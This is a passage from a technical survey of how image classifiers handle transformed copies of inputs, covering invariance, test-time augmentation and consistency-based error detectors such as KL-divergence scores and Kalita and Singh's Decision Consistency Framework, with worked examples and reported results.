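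Moskalev and colleagues then gradually blended the digits into clothing pictures. The network that had learned invariance from augmentation lost it after a little blending, while the other two networks stayed invariant. Staying invariant did not always protect accuracy, since the network with the penalty kept more of its accuracy than the augmented one under shifts but not under rotations.

The penalty also cost accuracy from the start, about six points for rotation. Moskalev and colleagues trace this to a side effect, which they first derive for a linear network with weight matrix W. Let ε = x − Gx be the difference between an image and its transformed copy. Minimising the logit error gives

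W(t) = W(0) exp(−εεᵀt)

As training time t grows, the network's response to the direction ε shrinks towards zero. In this simple case, its responses to other directions stay the same, so none grows to make up for the loss. But in the five-layer network, the measured maximum sensitivity to input changes of any kind had also fallen. Some of the changes it had become less sensitive to presumably helped tell the classes apart.

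### Stable predictions with moving features

In *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?*, Chen, Foit and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in much larger networks. Histology images show thin slices of stained tissue, which have no natural "up", so a classifier should give the same answer under all eight combinations of quarter turns and mirror flips. Chen and colleagues tested nine networks pretrained on tissue images and six general-purpose ones. They kept each network fixed and trained only a final linear layer on each of four datasets of small tissue patches.

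The label from a single view matched the label after averaging over all eight views on 97.0% of patches for the histology networks and 91.2% for the general ones. But the features of both groups changed about as much between views, so the higher agreement doesn't show that the histology networks had learned to ignore orientation. The average cosine similarity between the features of two views, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.953 for the histology networks and 0.942 for the general ones. A network with built-in invariance reached about 0.999.

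The explanation lies in the distance to the decision boundary. For the two most likely classes i and j, with weight vectors wᵢ and wⱼ, this distance is the logit margin divided by the length of wᵢ − wⱼ:

m = (zᵢ − zⱼ) / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖

Only movement along the direction wᵢ − wⱼ can change which of the two classes scores higher. If m is smaller than s, the standard deviation of the eight views along that direction, the views are likely to fall on both sides of the boundary. On the hardest dataset, with 31 tissue types, m was smaller than s for 9.9% of patches with the histology networks and 33.9% with the general ones. In terms of the earlier camera example, the histology networks had a larger m and about the same k.

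Chen and colleagues tested what predicts whether averaging changes a patch's label. The distance m had an AUROC of 0.947, while the similarity of the features across views had an AUROC of only 0.568, close to chance. A detector that measures how far the features move would therefore miss most of what determines whether the label changes.

You can't tell how invariant a classifier's features are from its predictions alone. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) shows this by adding features that the last layer ignores. Every logit stays the same, but the measured invariance of the features to flips and crops changes substantially.

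### How many errors come from missing invariance?

The histology study gives a rough estimate of how many errors come from missing invariance to quarter turns and flips. Averaging over all eight views makes any network invariant to these changes. If the missing invariance caused most errors, averaging should remove most of them.

Averaging removed few errors. Mean balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over classes) across the four datasets rose by 0.30 percentage points for the histology networks and 1.28 for the general ones. The general networks started at 71.5%, so their gain closed less than a twentieth of the gap to 100%. Averaging also made about one correct answer wrong for every 1.6 errors it corrected.

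Staining had a much larger effect. Laboratories differ in how strongly they dye tissue, and software can even out the colours afterwards. The histology networks reached 94.0% on patches with evened-out colours and 86.9% on a version without that step. Averaging over rotations and flips added only about 0.3 points in either case. Because colour affected these networks far more than orientation did, rotating a patch would be a poor way to look for errors caused by an unusual stain. Even if a missing invariance caused an error, as the hypothesis holds, a detector that applies the wrong transformation may miss it.

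### When a network ignores too much

A network can also make mistakes by ignoring changes that do alter the class, which Jacobsen and colleagues call excessive invariance. To study it, they built an invertible network, which keeps all the information in an image until its final output. Part of that output serves as the logits, and the rest, which they call the nuisance variables, does not affect the label. The network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, close to that of a ResNet-18.

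Because the network is invertible, the logits of one image can be combined with the nuisance variables of another to compute the image that produces exactly this combination. The result looked like the second image but had the same 1,000 logits as the first, so almost any visible content could be paired with any set of logits. Gradually adjusting the pixels produced similar, though approximate, matches for a standard ResNet-152.

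MSP and the other scores computed from the logits are identical for the original and the manipulated image, so no threshold on any of these scores can accept the correct answer and reject the wrong one.

Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the fault largely to cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using all of it. They demonstrated this by adding a clue to images of digits, either a single pixel whose position indicated the class or a type of background texture specific to each digit. A ResNet made no errors on the training images, but it had learned to ignore the shape of the digit. It misclassified 73.8% of the test images when they removed the pixel and 87.8% when they shuffled the textures.

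One remedy is to train a second classifier to predict the label from the nuisance variables, and to train the main network to prevent this. The main network then has to put evidence about the class into the logits. This reduced the invertible network's error from 57.1% to 34.7% with the pixel removed, and from 73.7% to 60.0% with shuffled textures.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, searched for differences that a network ignores, without needing the network to be invertible. They adjusted random noise until its activations at a chosen layer nearly matched those of a natural image. They kept the result, a "model metamer", only if the network gave it the same label as the natural image. People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. For all ten standard vision networks, human recognition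 dropped to near chance for metamers made from the last layers, although the networks recognised these metamers as well as the natural images. Many of them looked like noise.

Metamers look noisy partly because of the search method. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searched for ignored changes without using gradients. For standard networks, the images it found at late layers were much easier for other networks to recognise than metamers were. Metamers therefore show that a network accepts some meaningless images, but not how common such images are among all those it treats alike. A camera is also unlikely to produce a metamer. The digits with extra clues are closer to errors in normal use, because real photographs often contain backgrounds that usually, but not always, go with a class.

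Training against small attacks doesn't reliably help, because it teaches a network to keep its label for every image within a certain distance of a training image. If the true class changes within that distance, the network learns to ignore the change. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen (2019) reports that networks trained this way were more vulnerable to these changes than undefended ones. Feather and colleagues found that the same kind of training made metamers easier for people to recognise, though still not fully recognisable. The training may therefore remove some unwanted invariances far from natural images while adding others close to them.

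Errors from excessive invariance can be stable, meaning that the label stays the same when the image is transformed. Suppose a network that relies on background texture is given a 7 on the texture that accompanied 3s in training. Brightening the image or rotating it by a few degrees leaves the texture recognisable, so the network labels every copy a 3. A detector that looks for changing predictions would accept that label. Some of the artificially constructed images might still be unstable, because two images with equal logits can react differently to a transformation. But the fault itself doesn't make the label change, so transformations that preserve the misleading clue can't expose it. Stable errors also occur in ordinary data, as Kalita and Singh found with retinal scans.

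### From whole test sets to single images

The strong correlations that Deng and colleagues found are between scores averaged over whole test sets, so they don't show that an unstable prediction is probably wrong. We can imagine two networks, each tested on 100 images and one transformed copy of each image.

| | Correct answers | Correct answers that change | Wrong answers | Wrong answers that change |
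|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 80 | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| Network B | 60 | 24 | 40 | 16 |

Network A is more accurate than network B and more stable, since 20 of its answers change compared with 40 of B's. Across more networks like these, accuracy and stability could correlate perfectly. But 4 of the 20 answers that change in network A are wrong, as are 16 of the 40 in network B. These rates, 20% and 40%, are the same as the networks' overall error rates. Within each network, instability therefore doesn't help identify which answers are wrong, and its AUROC as an error detector is 0.5.

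The same can happen with one network on several test sets. Heavier blur may cause more errors and more label changes, but on different images. Deng and colleagues propose using EI to choose between networks or to estimate accuracy on unlabelled images, and a correlation between averages is enough for both. Using EI to decide whether to accept a particular answer would require testing it on individual images, which they did not do.

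Such a test must also account for the classifier's confidence. In the histology study, the entropy of a single prediction separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.849 for the histology networks and 0.816 for the general ones. The same entropy predicted which labels would change under averaging, with an AUROC of 0.925. Labels changed mostly where the classifier was already unsure, so much of the information about errors that these changes could provide was available from the original prediction. On clean images, Kalita and Singh found that label consistency detected errors less well than MSP in every family of networks they tried.

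## Comparing predictions on transformed copies of an image

Comparing the full set of class scores across transformed copies of an image can reveal changes that comparing only the labels would miss. For example, flipping a photograph might lower the probability of "cat" from 0.99 to 0.51 without changing the label, and that drop may be a sign of a mistake. Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018), in *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*, train a small network to detect mistakes from the scores for several copies. Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019), in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, add a simpler detector that reduces the comparison to one number. Both detectors need only the classifier's outputs, so they work with any trained classifier.

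### The trained detector of 2018

The 2018 detector uses five transformations: a horizontal flip, a slight horizontal blur, conversion to grayscale, higher contrast, and a gamma correction that brightens the image a little. The classifier processes the original and all five copies, which takes six passes instead of one.

The detector then sorts the classes by their logits for the original image, from highest to lowest, and lists every copy's logits in that order. Suppose the earlier toy network gives a photograph the logits 3 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for fox, and gives its flipped copy 2, 2.5 and 0. The detector's input is then (3, 2, 0, 2, 2.5, 0). The input would be the same if those logits belonged to dog, fox and cat instead. This ordering hides which class the classifier chose but keeps the logits' values, and Bahat and Shakhnarovich found that it helped in most cases.

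When there are many classes, the detector keeps only those that scored highest on the original image. It kept 20 for ImageNet, which gives 6 × 20 = 120 numbers per image. A network with two hidden layers turns these numbers into a probability that the classifier's label is wrong. The network learns from labelled images that the classifier did not train on, because a classifier makes unusually few mistakes on its own training images.

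### How much the copies add

Bahat and Shakhnarovich tested the detector on CIFAR-100, ImageNet and STL-10, a set of 96×96-pixel photographs in ten classes. They also trained a version that used only the original image's logits. Comparing the two versions shows how much of the benefit comes from the transformed copies and how much comes from training a detector.

| | STL-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
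|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's accuracy | 71.8% | 58.8% | 81% |
| AUROC of MSP | 0.806 | 0.834 | 0.842 |
| AUROC of trained detector, original only | 0.814 | 0.848 | 0.866 |
| AUROC of trained detector, original and five copies | 0.846 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

The full detector beat MSP on all three datasets, but the transformed copies contributed different shares of the gain. On STL-10, training a detector on the original logits added 0.008 and the copies added 0.032. On ImageNet, training the detector added 0.024 and the copies added 0.009. Someone with a strong ImageNet classifier and some spare labelled images could therefore get most of the improvement by running the classifier once per image.

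The other baselines were Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats the prediction with random parts of the network switched off, and a distance-based score by Mandelbaum and Weinshall, which uses the classifier's internal features. Dropout did about as well as MSP. The distance-based score did worse than MSP on the ordinary classifiers but much better on ones that its developers had trained to suit it. On an STL-10 classifier fine-tuned with adversarial examples, it reached 0.866, close to the full detector's 0.868.

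The transformed copies helped more when some images showed classes missing from the training data. Bahat and Shakhnarovich trained small classifiers on eight of the ten STL-10 classes and tested them on all ten, so every prediction on an image from the other two was wrong. Averaged over ten choices of missing classes, the AUROC was 0.715 for MSP, 0.716 for the detector using only the original image, and 0.762 for the detector using the copies as well. These classifiers were only about 57% accurate on the classes they knew, so the result may not hold for more accurate classifiers.

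### The KL-divergence score of 2019

The 2019 paper keeps the trained detector for ordinary errors and adds a score that needs no training. It compares the softmax probabilities p for the original with the probabilities q for one transformed copy, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(p‖q) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ)

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and increases as they differ more. The detector rejects the label if the divergence exceeds a threshold τ.

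For the photograph above, the logits (3, 2, 0) give p = (0.705, 0.260, 0.035), and the flipped copy's logits (2, 2.5, 0) give q = (0.359, 0.592, 0.049). The three terms of the sum are:

- cat: 0.705 × log(0.705 / 0.359) ≈ 0.476
- dog: 0.260 × log(0.260 / 0.592) ≈ −0.214
- fox: 0.035 × log(0.035 / 0.049) ≈ −0.011

The score is therefore about 0.25. If the flipped copy had the logits (2.8, 2, 0) instead, the score would be only 0.004. A threshold of 0.1 would reject the label in the first case and accept it in the second.

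The softmax temperature T changes how much the leading class affects the score. The softmax divides every logit by T, which is normally 1, before taking exponentials. Lowering T pushes the largest probability towards 1 and the rest towards 0. At T = 0.12, one of the values Bahat and colleagues used, the score in the first case rises from 0.25 to about 4.2, because almost all the probability is now on "cat" for the original and on "dog" for the copy. In the second case, the score falls from 0.004 to below 0.001, because "cat" leads clearly for both images.

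The score measures only how much the prediction changes between the two images, so it can miss an answer that is uncertain but stable. If both images produced the probabilities (0.34, 0.33, 0.33), the divergence would be zero and the detector would accept the label, although MSP would give it almost the lowest possible confidence. The trained detector avoids this problem because it receives the logits.

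*TriScore* (2026) uses a similar score to detect OOD images. It averages the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of KL, between the prediction on the original and the predictions on two copies, one flipped and one cropped to 90% of its size.

### Results on natural errors

Bahat and colleagues compared the KL score with MSP, among other baselines, at detecting natural errors, their term for mistakes on unattacked images. The KL score did only slightly better than MSP, with an AUROC of 0.814 against 0.806 on STL-10, 0.835 against 0.834 on CIFAR-100, and 0.852 against 0.842 on ImageNet. On classifiers fine-tuned with adversarial examples, it did worse than MSP, at 0.801 against 0.813 on STL-10 and 0.825 against 0.842 on CIFAR-100.

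The trained detector did better than both, but its AUROC values match those in the 2018 paper to three decimals, so they aren't independent evidence that it works. The next section covers Kalita and Singh's later tests of whether disagreement between copies adds any information beyond the classifier's confidence.

### Results on attacked images

For attacks, AUROC measures how well a score separates attacked images from unattacked ones. Bahat and colleagues used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a very small change to the pixels that produces a wrong label. They again compared the KL score with MSP and dropout.

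When the attacker ignored the detector, the KL score with a horizontal flip worked well, reaching 0.966 on ImageNet and 0.936 and 0.976 on two CIFAR-10 classifiers. These attacks were untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as a success. An attacker can also make the classifier more confident in the wrong label, which requires a slightly larger change to the image. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the scores of MSP and dropout to about 0.5 or below, while the KL score still detected the attacks. MSP fails because the attack directly raises the probability it relies on, but flipping the image may still change the prediction.

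An attacker who knows the detector can look for an image that fools the classifier and keeps the KL score low. Bahat and colleagues tested this on 250 ImageNet images with targeted attacks, which aim for one specific wrong label. They set the threshold to give 1% false alarms and compared versions of their own detector, without MSP.

| Attack and detector (horizontal flip) | Attacks that got past | Average distortion |
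|---|---|---|
| Attacker ignores the detector | 2% | 0.75 |
| Attacker knows the detector, T = 1 | 100% | 1.64 |
| Attacker knows the detector, T = 0.12 | 53% | 7.54 |

Distortion is measured on a pixel scale from 0 to 255. At the normal temperature, every attack went undetected with changes too small to see. At the low temperature, about half still went undetected, but the changes were visible. Bahat and colleagues explain that a low temperature concentrates the comparison on the top few classes, which makes the attacker's task harder.

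The protection was weaker against untargeted attacks. An attacker who knew the detector needed a distortion of only about 1.4, which isn't easy to see. Bahat and colleagues consider these attacks less interesting on ImageNet, where the wrong label may just be a similar breed of dog, but a wrong breed is still an error for misclassification detection.

### Transformations the network ignores

If the classifier's output is the same for every image and its copy, the KL score is always zero and its AUROC is 0.5. This happened with one of Kalita and Singh's six transformations, a 2° rotation of 28×28-pixel retinal scans, which left every image unchanged. The outermost pixels lie 13.5 pixels from the centre line, so the rotation moves them less than half a pixel along either axis, and rounding returns them to their original positions.

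Bahat and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 classifiers, one trained with flipped copies of images and one without, and found no meaningful difference in how well the detector worked. They explain that training on flipped copies doesn't force a network to give the same output for an image and its flipped copy, which fits the experiments by Lyle and by Moskalev and colleagues.

A transformation can also change the output too much even when the classifier is right. Grayscale was the weakest of the five in the 2018 tests on STL-10. The KL score alone had an AUROC of 0.708 with grayscale and 0.809 with a flip. Colour often helps identify the class, so removing it probably also changes the output for many images the classifier gets right. But adding the grayscale copy to the trained detector raised its AUROC from 0.813 to 0.822, about as much as adding the gamma-corrected copy. A detector that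 learns how correct predictions usually respond can use a transformation that works poorly with a plain threshold.

### Transformations that change the class

Test-time augmentation (TTA) also provides evidence on which transformations preserve the class. TTA, which Chen and colleagues applied to histology images, averages the outputs for the copies to get a new prediction instead of comparing them. It aims to correct errors rather than flag them, although the averaged confidence can also serve as a detector's score.

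In *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation*, Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues (2020) examined which predictions change when a classifier's outputs are averaged across 30 copies of each image, made by combining flips, crops and slight zooms. Averaging nearly always raised accuracy, but a little over a third of the ResNet-18 labels it changed on ImageNet ended up wrong. Crops favour small or off-centre objects, so a "palace" could become a "dome". Zooming in on an Egyptian cat emphasised its fur, which led to the label "tabby".

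Whether a crop is harmless can also depend on the class. In a set of flower photographs, averaging helped most with roses, whose petal texture remains visible in a crop. It hurt bougainvilleas most, probably because crops often cut off the white stamen that identifies them. A detector that compares the copies would be prone to false alarms on bougainvilleas. The 2018 detector can't learn to tolerate more disagreement for that class, because sorting the logits removes the information about which class each one belongs to. Shanmugam and colleagues instead learned a separate weight for each transformation, or for each combination of transformation and class, which raised accuracy by up to 2.5%.

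### When averaging hurts on medical images

In April 2026, Medeiros (2026), in *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, reported much larger losses on medical images of 28×28 pixels. The transformations included flips, rotations of up to 15°, crops, blur, and changes in brightness and contrast. Averaging over 50 transformed copies lowered accuracy in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and model. The two convolutional networks gave these results:

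| Images | Small network, original → averaged | ResNet-18, original → averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Bowel tissue | 88.1% → 59.6% | 87.0% → 55.4% |
| Skin lesions | 75.7% → 73.2% | 74.2% → 75.8% |
| Blood cells | 94.5% → 79.8% | 95.7% → 85.7% |

Averaging over more copies removed only part of the damage. On bowel tissue, the small network lost 37 points with one copy and still lost nearly 29 with 50. This suggests that the copies did more than add random noise, since averaging should remove most of the damage from noise. Including the original image in the average reduced the loss with one copy to 8.6 points, but made little difference with ten or more copies.

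Medeiros mainly blames a mismatch with training. The networks had trained on unaltered images, and both convolutional networks use batch normalisation, which rescales activations using averages stored during training. Transformed images shift the activations away from those averages. With ten copies, recomputing the averages on transformed images cut the ResNet's loss on blood cells from 7.2 points to 1.3, but recomputing made accuracy worse on bowel tissue. Batch normalisation can't be the whole explanation, since two simpler models without it lost about 8 and 9 points on blood cells.

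Some transformations may also have removed evidence about the class. Rotating a 28-pixel image by 15° moves its outer pixels by more than three places and requires the software to recompute their values. This can blur the fine texture that identifies the tissue, even though the tissue's orientation should not matter in principle. Chen and colleagues used quarter turns and flips on histology images, which only rearrange the pixels, and averaging predictions over these transformations slightly raised accuracy. Medeiros expects less damage at higher resolutions and did not test pretrained networks.

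The study measured accuracy, not error detection, but its results imply a problem for detectors that compare copies. On bowel tissue, classifying a single transformed copy of each image instead of the original lowered the ResNet-18's 87% accuracy by up to 43 percentage points. In the worst case, at least 43 of every 87 correct labels must therefore have changed, so a detector that rejected every changed label would have rejected about half of the correct answers.

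## Does prediction consistency add to softmax confidence?

Classifying several transformed copies of every image takes extra computation, so it is only worthwhile if it exposes errors that the confidence of the original prediction would miss. In October 2026, Kalita and Singh tested this in 201 runs with many networks and four datasets. On clean images, measuring how much the prediction changed across copies did worse than MSP and added almost nothing to it. It helped on noisy and attacked images, where the classifier's confidence is misleading.

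### The Decision Consistency Framework

Kalita and Singh's method, the Decision Consistency Framework, classifies the original image and six mildly transformed copies. The table gives the share of predicted labels that each transformation changed, averaged over four convolutional networks. The networks were pretrained on ImageNet, and Kalita and Singh trained only a new last layer for each dataset.

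| Transformation | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 2° | 9.8% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Brightness raised by 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 3.7% |
| Contrast raised by 10% | 2.5% | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| Faint Gaussian noise | 6.1% | 1.8% | 21.9% |
| Slight blur | 9.1% | 2.2% | 14.9% |
| JPEG compression (quality 75) | 21.7% | 5.1% | 2.3% |

How much an image's pixels change is a poor predictor of whether the classifier's label will change. On CIFAR-10, brightening changed pixel values about twice as much as JPEG compression did, but it changed far fewer predicted labels.

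Label stability (LS) is the share of the six copies that keep the original label. Confidence deviation (CD) is the average change in the highest softmax probability:

CD = (1/6) Σₖ |c − cₖ|

Here c is the MSP of the original image and cₖ is the MSP of copy k. The consistency score (CS) combines the two with equal weight:

CS = ½ LS + ½ (1 − CD)

If the classifier still labels five of the six copies "cat" and its confidence changes by 0.04 on average, LS is 0.833 and CS is ½ × 0.833 + ½ × 0.96, or about 0.90.

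Both parts have weaknesses as ways to rank predictions. LS can take only seven values, and most images tie at the highest one, so LS can't rank them against each other. On STL-10, about 97.6% of the copies kept their label, so at least 85% of the images must have kept theirs on all six copies.

CD depends heavily on the classifier's initial confidence. If a transformation changes the toy network's logits (3, 2, 0) by (−0.4, 0.3, 0), MSP falls from 0.705 to 0.551. The same change to the logits (8, 2, 0) lowers MSP only from 0.997 to 0.995. A small CD may therefore just reflect a high MSP. CD also compares the highest probabilities even when they belong to different classes, so a switch from "cat" at 0.7 to "dog" at 0.7 counts as no change.

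### How far the logits must move to change a label

A transformation changes the label only if it moves the logits far enough to close the gap between the top class and another class. Let z be the original logits and z + Δ the logits of a copy. The displacement Δ has one entry per class, and its size ‖Δ‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Kalita and Singh prove that if the label changes, the logit margin γ of the original image satisfies

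γ ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖

To see why, suppose the label changes from class a to class b. Class b must have caught up with class a:

z_b + Δ_b ≥ z_a + Δ_a, and so z_a − z_b ≤ Δ_b − Δ_a

The left side of the second inequality is at least γ, because the margin is the gap between a and its closest rival. The right side is at most |Δ_a| + |Δ_b|. For any two numbers u and v,

(|u| + |v|)² = 2(u² + v²) − (|u| − |v|)² ≤ 2(u² + v²)

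Therefore |Δ_a| + |Δ_b| ≤ √2 · √(Δ_a² + Δ_b²). The other entries of Δ can only increase its norm, so the sum is at most √2 ‖Δ‖, which completes the proof. The proof holds for any classifier and any transformation.

With logits (3, 2, 0), the margin is 1. The displacement (−0.4, 0.3, 0) has size 0.5, and √2 × 0.5 is about 0.71. This is less than the margin, so the displacement can't change the label, and the new logits (2.6, 2.3, 0) still give "cat". The displacement (−0.6, 0.6, 0) has size about 0.85, and √2 times that is 1.2, which is more than the margin. The new logits are (2.4, 2.6, 0), so the label changes to "dog".

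A large displacement can leave the label unchanged. For example, (0.6, −0.6, 0) also has size 0.85, but it widens the margin from 1 to 2.2. The constant √2 can't be any smaller, since the displacement (−0.5, 0.5, 0) brings the top two classes to a tie.

### When copies are redundant

Whether a label changes depends on the original logits and the displacement. The user already has the original logits, so the copies can add information only through the displacement.

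A network might give the same logits, (3, 2, 0), to a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a dog, and so label both "cat" with equal softmax confidence. Comparing its predictions on transformed copies of each photograph can help identify the wrong label only if transformations tend to change the logits differently when the original prediction is wrong.

Kalita and Singh state this as a redundancy condition. Let Z be 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the displacements are independent of Z once the original logits z are known, then

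P(Z = 1 | z, LS, CD) = P(Z = 1 | z)

In that case, no score computed from z, LS and CD can have a higher AUROC than P(Z = 1 | z). This also applies to the KL-divergence score from the previous section, which depends only on the original logits and the displacement. Another score could still have a higher AUROC than MSP, because MSP only approximates P(Z = 1 | z), the best score computable from the full set of logits.

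To test the condition, Kalita and Singh sorted the images in each of 84 frozen-network runs into ten groups by logit margin. Images within a group have similar margins, so any remaining difference between right and wrong predictions should come from something else. The size of the displacement separated right from wrong predictions with an average AUROC of 0.515, exceeding 0.5 in only 37 of the 84 runs. LS reached 0.535, and even this small advantage could come from remaining margin differences within the groups. Adding both to a model that already used the margin raised its AUROC by 0.003.

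This test measured the size of the displacement but not its direction, which also matters, as the example with (0.6, −0.6, 0) shows. Bahat and Shakhnarovich's trained detector received the full logits of every copy, so it could also use the direction. That may be one reason the copies improved their detector on ordinary images. Shin and Kim report a similar redundancy for distances between internal features (covered in a later section).

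### Error detection on clean images

Kalita and Singh compared CS with MSP and other standard scores on CIFAR-10, STL-10, a set of scene photographs and a set of retinal scans. The table gives the average AUROC for separating right from wrong predictions.

| Networks | Runs | MSP | Logit margin | CS | LS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks | 48 | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
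| Frozen vision transformers | 36 | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Networks trained entirely on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.921 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| Thirteen varied frozen networks on CIFAR-10 | 39 | 0.865 | 0.870 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
| Ensembles of five last layers | 36 | 0.851 | – | 0.786 | 0.678 |

CS did worse than MSP in every group. For the frozen convolutional networks, the difference was 0.057 (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.073). The difference was smallest for the networks trained entirely on CIFAR-10, so the frozen networks may understate how well CS would do in a fully trained classifier.

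Each run used only 1,000 images, so individual results are noisy. CS beat MSP in six of the 36 transformer runs, but all six were on STL-10, where the transformers made only about 20 errors per run. The overall pattern is more reliable because it appeared across many networks.

Kalita and Singh also tried to improve CS. The best of three other definitions of CD raised CS's average AUROC on the frozen convolutional networks from 0.819 to 0.833, still well below MSP's. Changing the weights of LS and CD made almost no difference. Stronger transformations lowered the AUROC. At the highest of five strengths, it fell from 0.903 to 0.755 for the networks trained entirely on CIFAR-10.

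CS also requires seven passes through the network instead of one, and its measured running time was 8 to 15 times as long.

The result may not carry over to large photographs, because most of the images were small, from 28 to 150 pixels across, and the study didn't test ImageNet classifiers on ImageNet itself. But *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) similarly found that none of nine other confidence scores consistently beat plain softmax confidence on medical images of up to 512 pixels.

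### Errors made with high confidence

Kalita and Singh's results give no sign that stability exposes the errors MSP misses on clean images, where the classifier is confident but wrong. Among predictions with an MSP of at least 0.90, LS had an AUROC of 0.508, which is close to guessing, while CS reached 0.692 and the logit margin 0.773. These figures are rough because each run had only about 15 errors among some 600 such predictions.

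*A3Rank* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a much more positive result. Its score starts with the classifier's confidence and falls when the classifier favours another class for transformed copies of the image. In one example, the classifier labelled an image "bird" with a probability of 0.95 but gave only one of four copies that label, which lowered the score to −1.19.

The A3Rank paper tested its method on small photographs with simulated snow, frost, fog or extra brightness. Each method ranked all the images by how suspicious they were. Among the images ranked most suspicious, A3Rank found about four times as many errors with confidence above 0.9 as the best competing method.

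This comparison doesn't show whether the copies add information at a given level of confidence. One competing method ranks images by how uncertain the softmax probabilities are, so it puts confident predictions at the bottom whether they are right or wrong. The tenth of CIFAR-10 images it ranked most suspicious included no errors with a confidence above 0.9. A3Rank also beat dropout, which doesn't rank by confidence alone. However, Wei and colleagues used only one architecture, a ResNet-20, and altered every image they ranked.

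### Averaging the copies instead

One score based on copies did beat MSP on clean images. Kalita and Singh averaged the softmax probabilities over flipped and slightly shifted copies of each image and used the highest average as the score. On the networks trained entirely on CIFAR-10, it reached an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for MSP. They had predicted that no score based on copies would beat MSP on these images.

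Their explanation is that averaging can give a better estimate of the probabilities, while disagreement between copies is only a second, noisier measure of the same uncertainty. This is compatible with the redundancy condition, because MSP isn't the best possible score from the original logits. But averaging didn't improve on MSP for the thirteen varied frozen networks. Both scored 0.865, while the share of copies that agreed on the label scored 0.742.

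Averaging predictions over augmented copies of an image has also helped with related tasks. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) found that it improved the probabilities of most kinds of ensemble, especially on ImageNet. *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction* (2025) used it in conformal prediction, where a classifier outputs a set of labels that contains the true one at a chosen rate. Learning how to combine the copies' predictions made these sets 10% smaller on average, and 14% smaller when the test images differed from the training data, without lowering the rate.

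Averaging can also lower accuracy and make confidence less reliable, as Medeiros found on small medical images. For a small network on blood cells, it raised the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.011 to 0.136. The choice of transformation also mattered. Averaging over 25 copies made a ResNet-18 less accurate on the blood cells with either set of transformations tested. It classified 90.1% correctly when the copies differed only in brightness, contrast and blur, and 88.1% when they differed by flips, rotations and crops. Anyone who wants to use averaged confidence to detect mistakes should therefore first test it on labelled images of the same kind.

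### A guarantee against label changes

The √2 inequality also gives a way to predict, from the original image alone, that none of the six transformations would change its label. Kalita and Singh call this a no-flip certificate. It borrows a method from conformal prediction and works as follows:

1. Take a set of calibration images, which don't need labels. For each image, compute R = √2 × the size of the largest of its six displacements.
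2. Choose an acceptable failure rate β and sort the values of R from smallest to largest. With 1,000 images and β = 0.05, the threshold q is the 951st value.
3. Certify a new image if its logit margin is greater than q.

If a transformation changes the label of a certified image, then by the inequality the image's R is at least as large as its margin, and therefore larger than q. When the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its R is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 ranks, so the chance that it exceeds q is at most 50/1,001, or just under 5%. The system needs only one pass to process the new image because it doesn't have to make the copies. Earlier certificates of this kind needed a bound on how fast the logits can change as the pixels change.

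The guarantee limits the share of all images that are both certified and unstable. It doesn't ensure that 95% of certified images are stable. Across the 84 runs with frozen networks, the method certified 23.2% of images at β = 0.05, so the guarantee alone would allow more than a fifth of certified images to be unstable. In practice, only 0.02% of all images were certified and then changed label.

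The certificate is about stability, but certified images were also more often correct, at 98.9% compared with 82.6% for the rest. Certification adds no information beyond the margin, since an image is certified when its margin is above a threshold. The share of certified images varied widely, from 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to 63.5% for transformers on STL-10. It was below 1% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where the guarantee doesn't formally apply because the images no longer match the calibration set.

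### Where consistency helps: noisy images

The redundancy condition should fail when something has distorted the original logits. Suppose two noisy photographs both produce the logits (3, 2, 0), but the evidence for "cat" comes from the animal in the first and mostly from the noise in the second. A slight blur removes some of the noise, so it is more likely to change the second prediction than the first.

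In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) used the same idea to detect attacks. They smoothed each image or reduced its number of colours, then checked how much the prediction changed. At a false alarm rate of about 5%, this caught 98% of attacks on handwritten digits and 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, when the attacks weren't designed to evade the detector.

Kalita and Singh tested the 14 networks trained entirely on CIFAR-10 with 19 image corruptions, including four kinds of noise. Averaged over all the corruptions, CS was still slightly worse than MSP, with an AUROC of 0.828 versus 0.835. But on the four kinds of noise, its AUROC was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the logit margin's. A score based on the blurred copy alone did best, at 0.878 versus 0.753 for the margin. On blurred images, the AUROC of CS was about 0.04 lower than the margin's.

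Consistency helped most where the classifier was most overconfident. On noisy images, its average confidence was 38 percentage points higher than its accuracy. Across the 19 corruptions, the rank correlation between this gap and the benefit of adding LS and CD to the confidence scores was 0.88.

Kalita and Singh measured that benefit by training a small model to combine all the scores. The model's gain on noisy images depended on which labelled images they trained it on.

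| Training images for the combined model | Gain in AUROC on noise |
|---|---|
| The same kind of noise | +0.13 |
| All other corruptions, including other kinds of noise | +0.067 |
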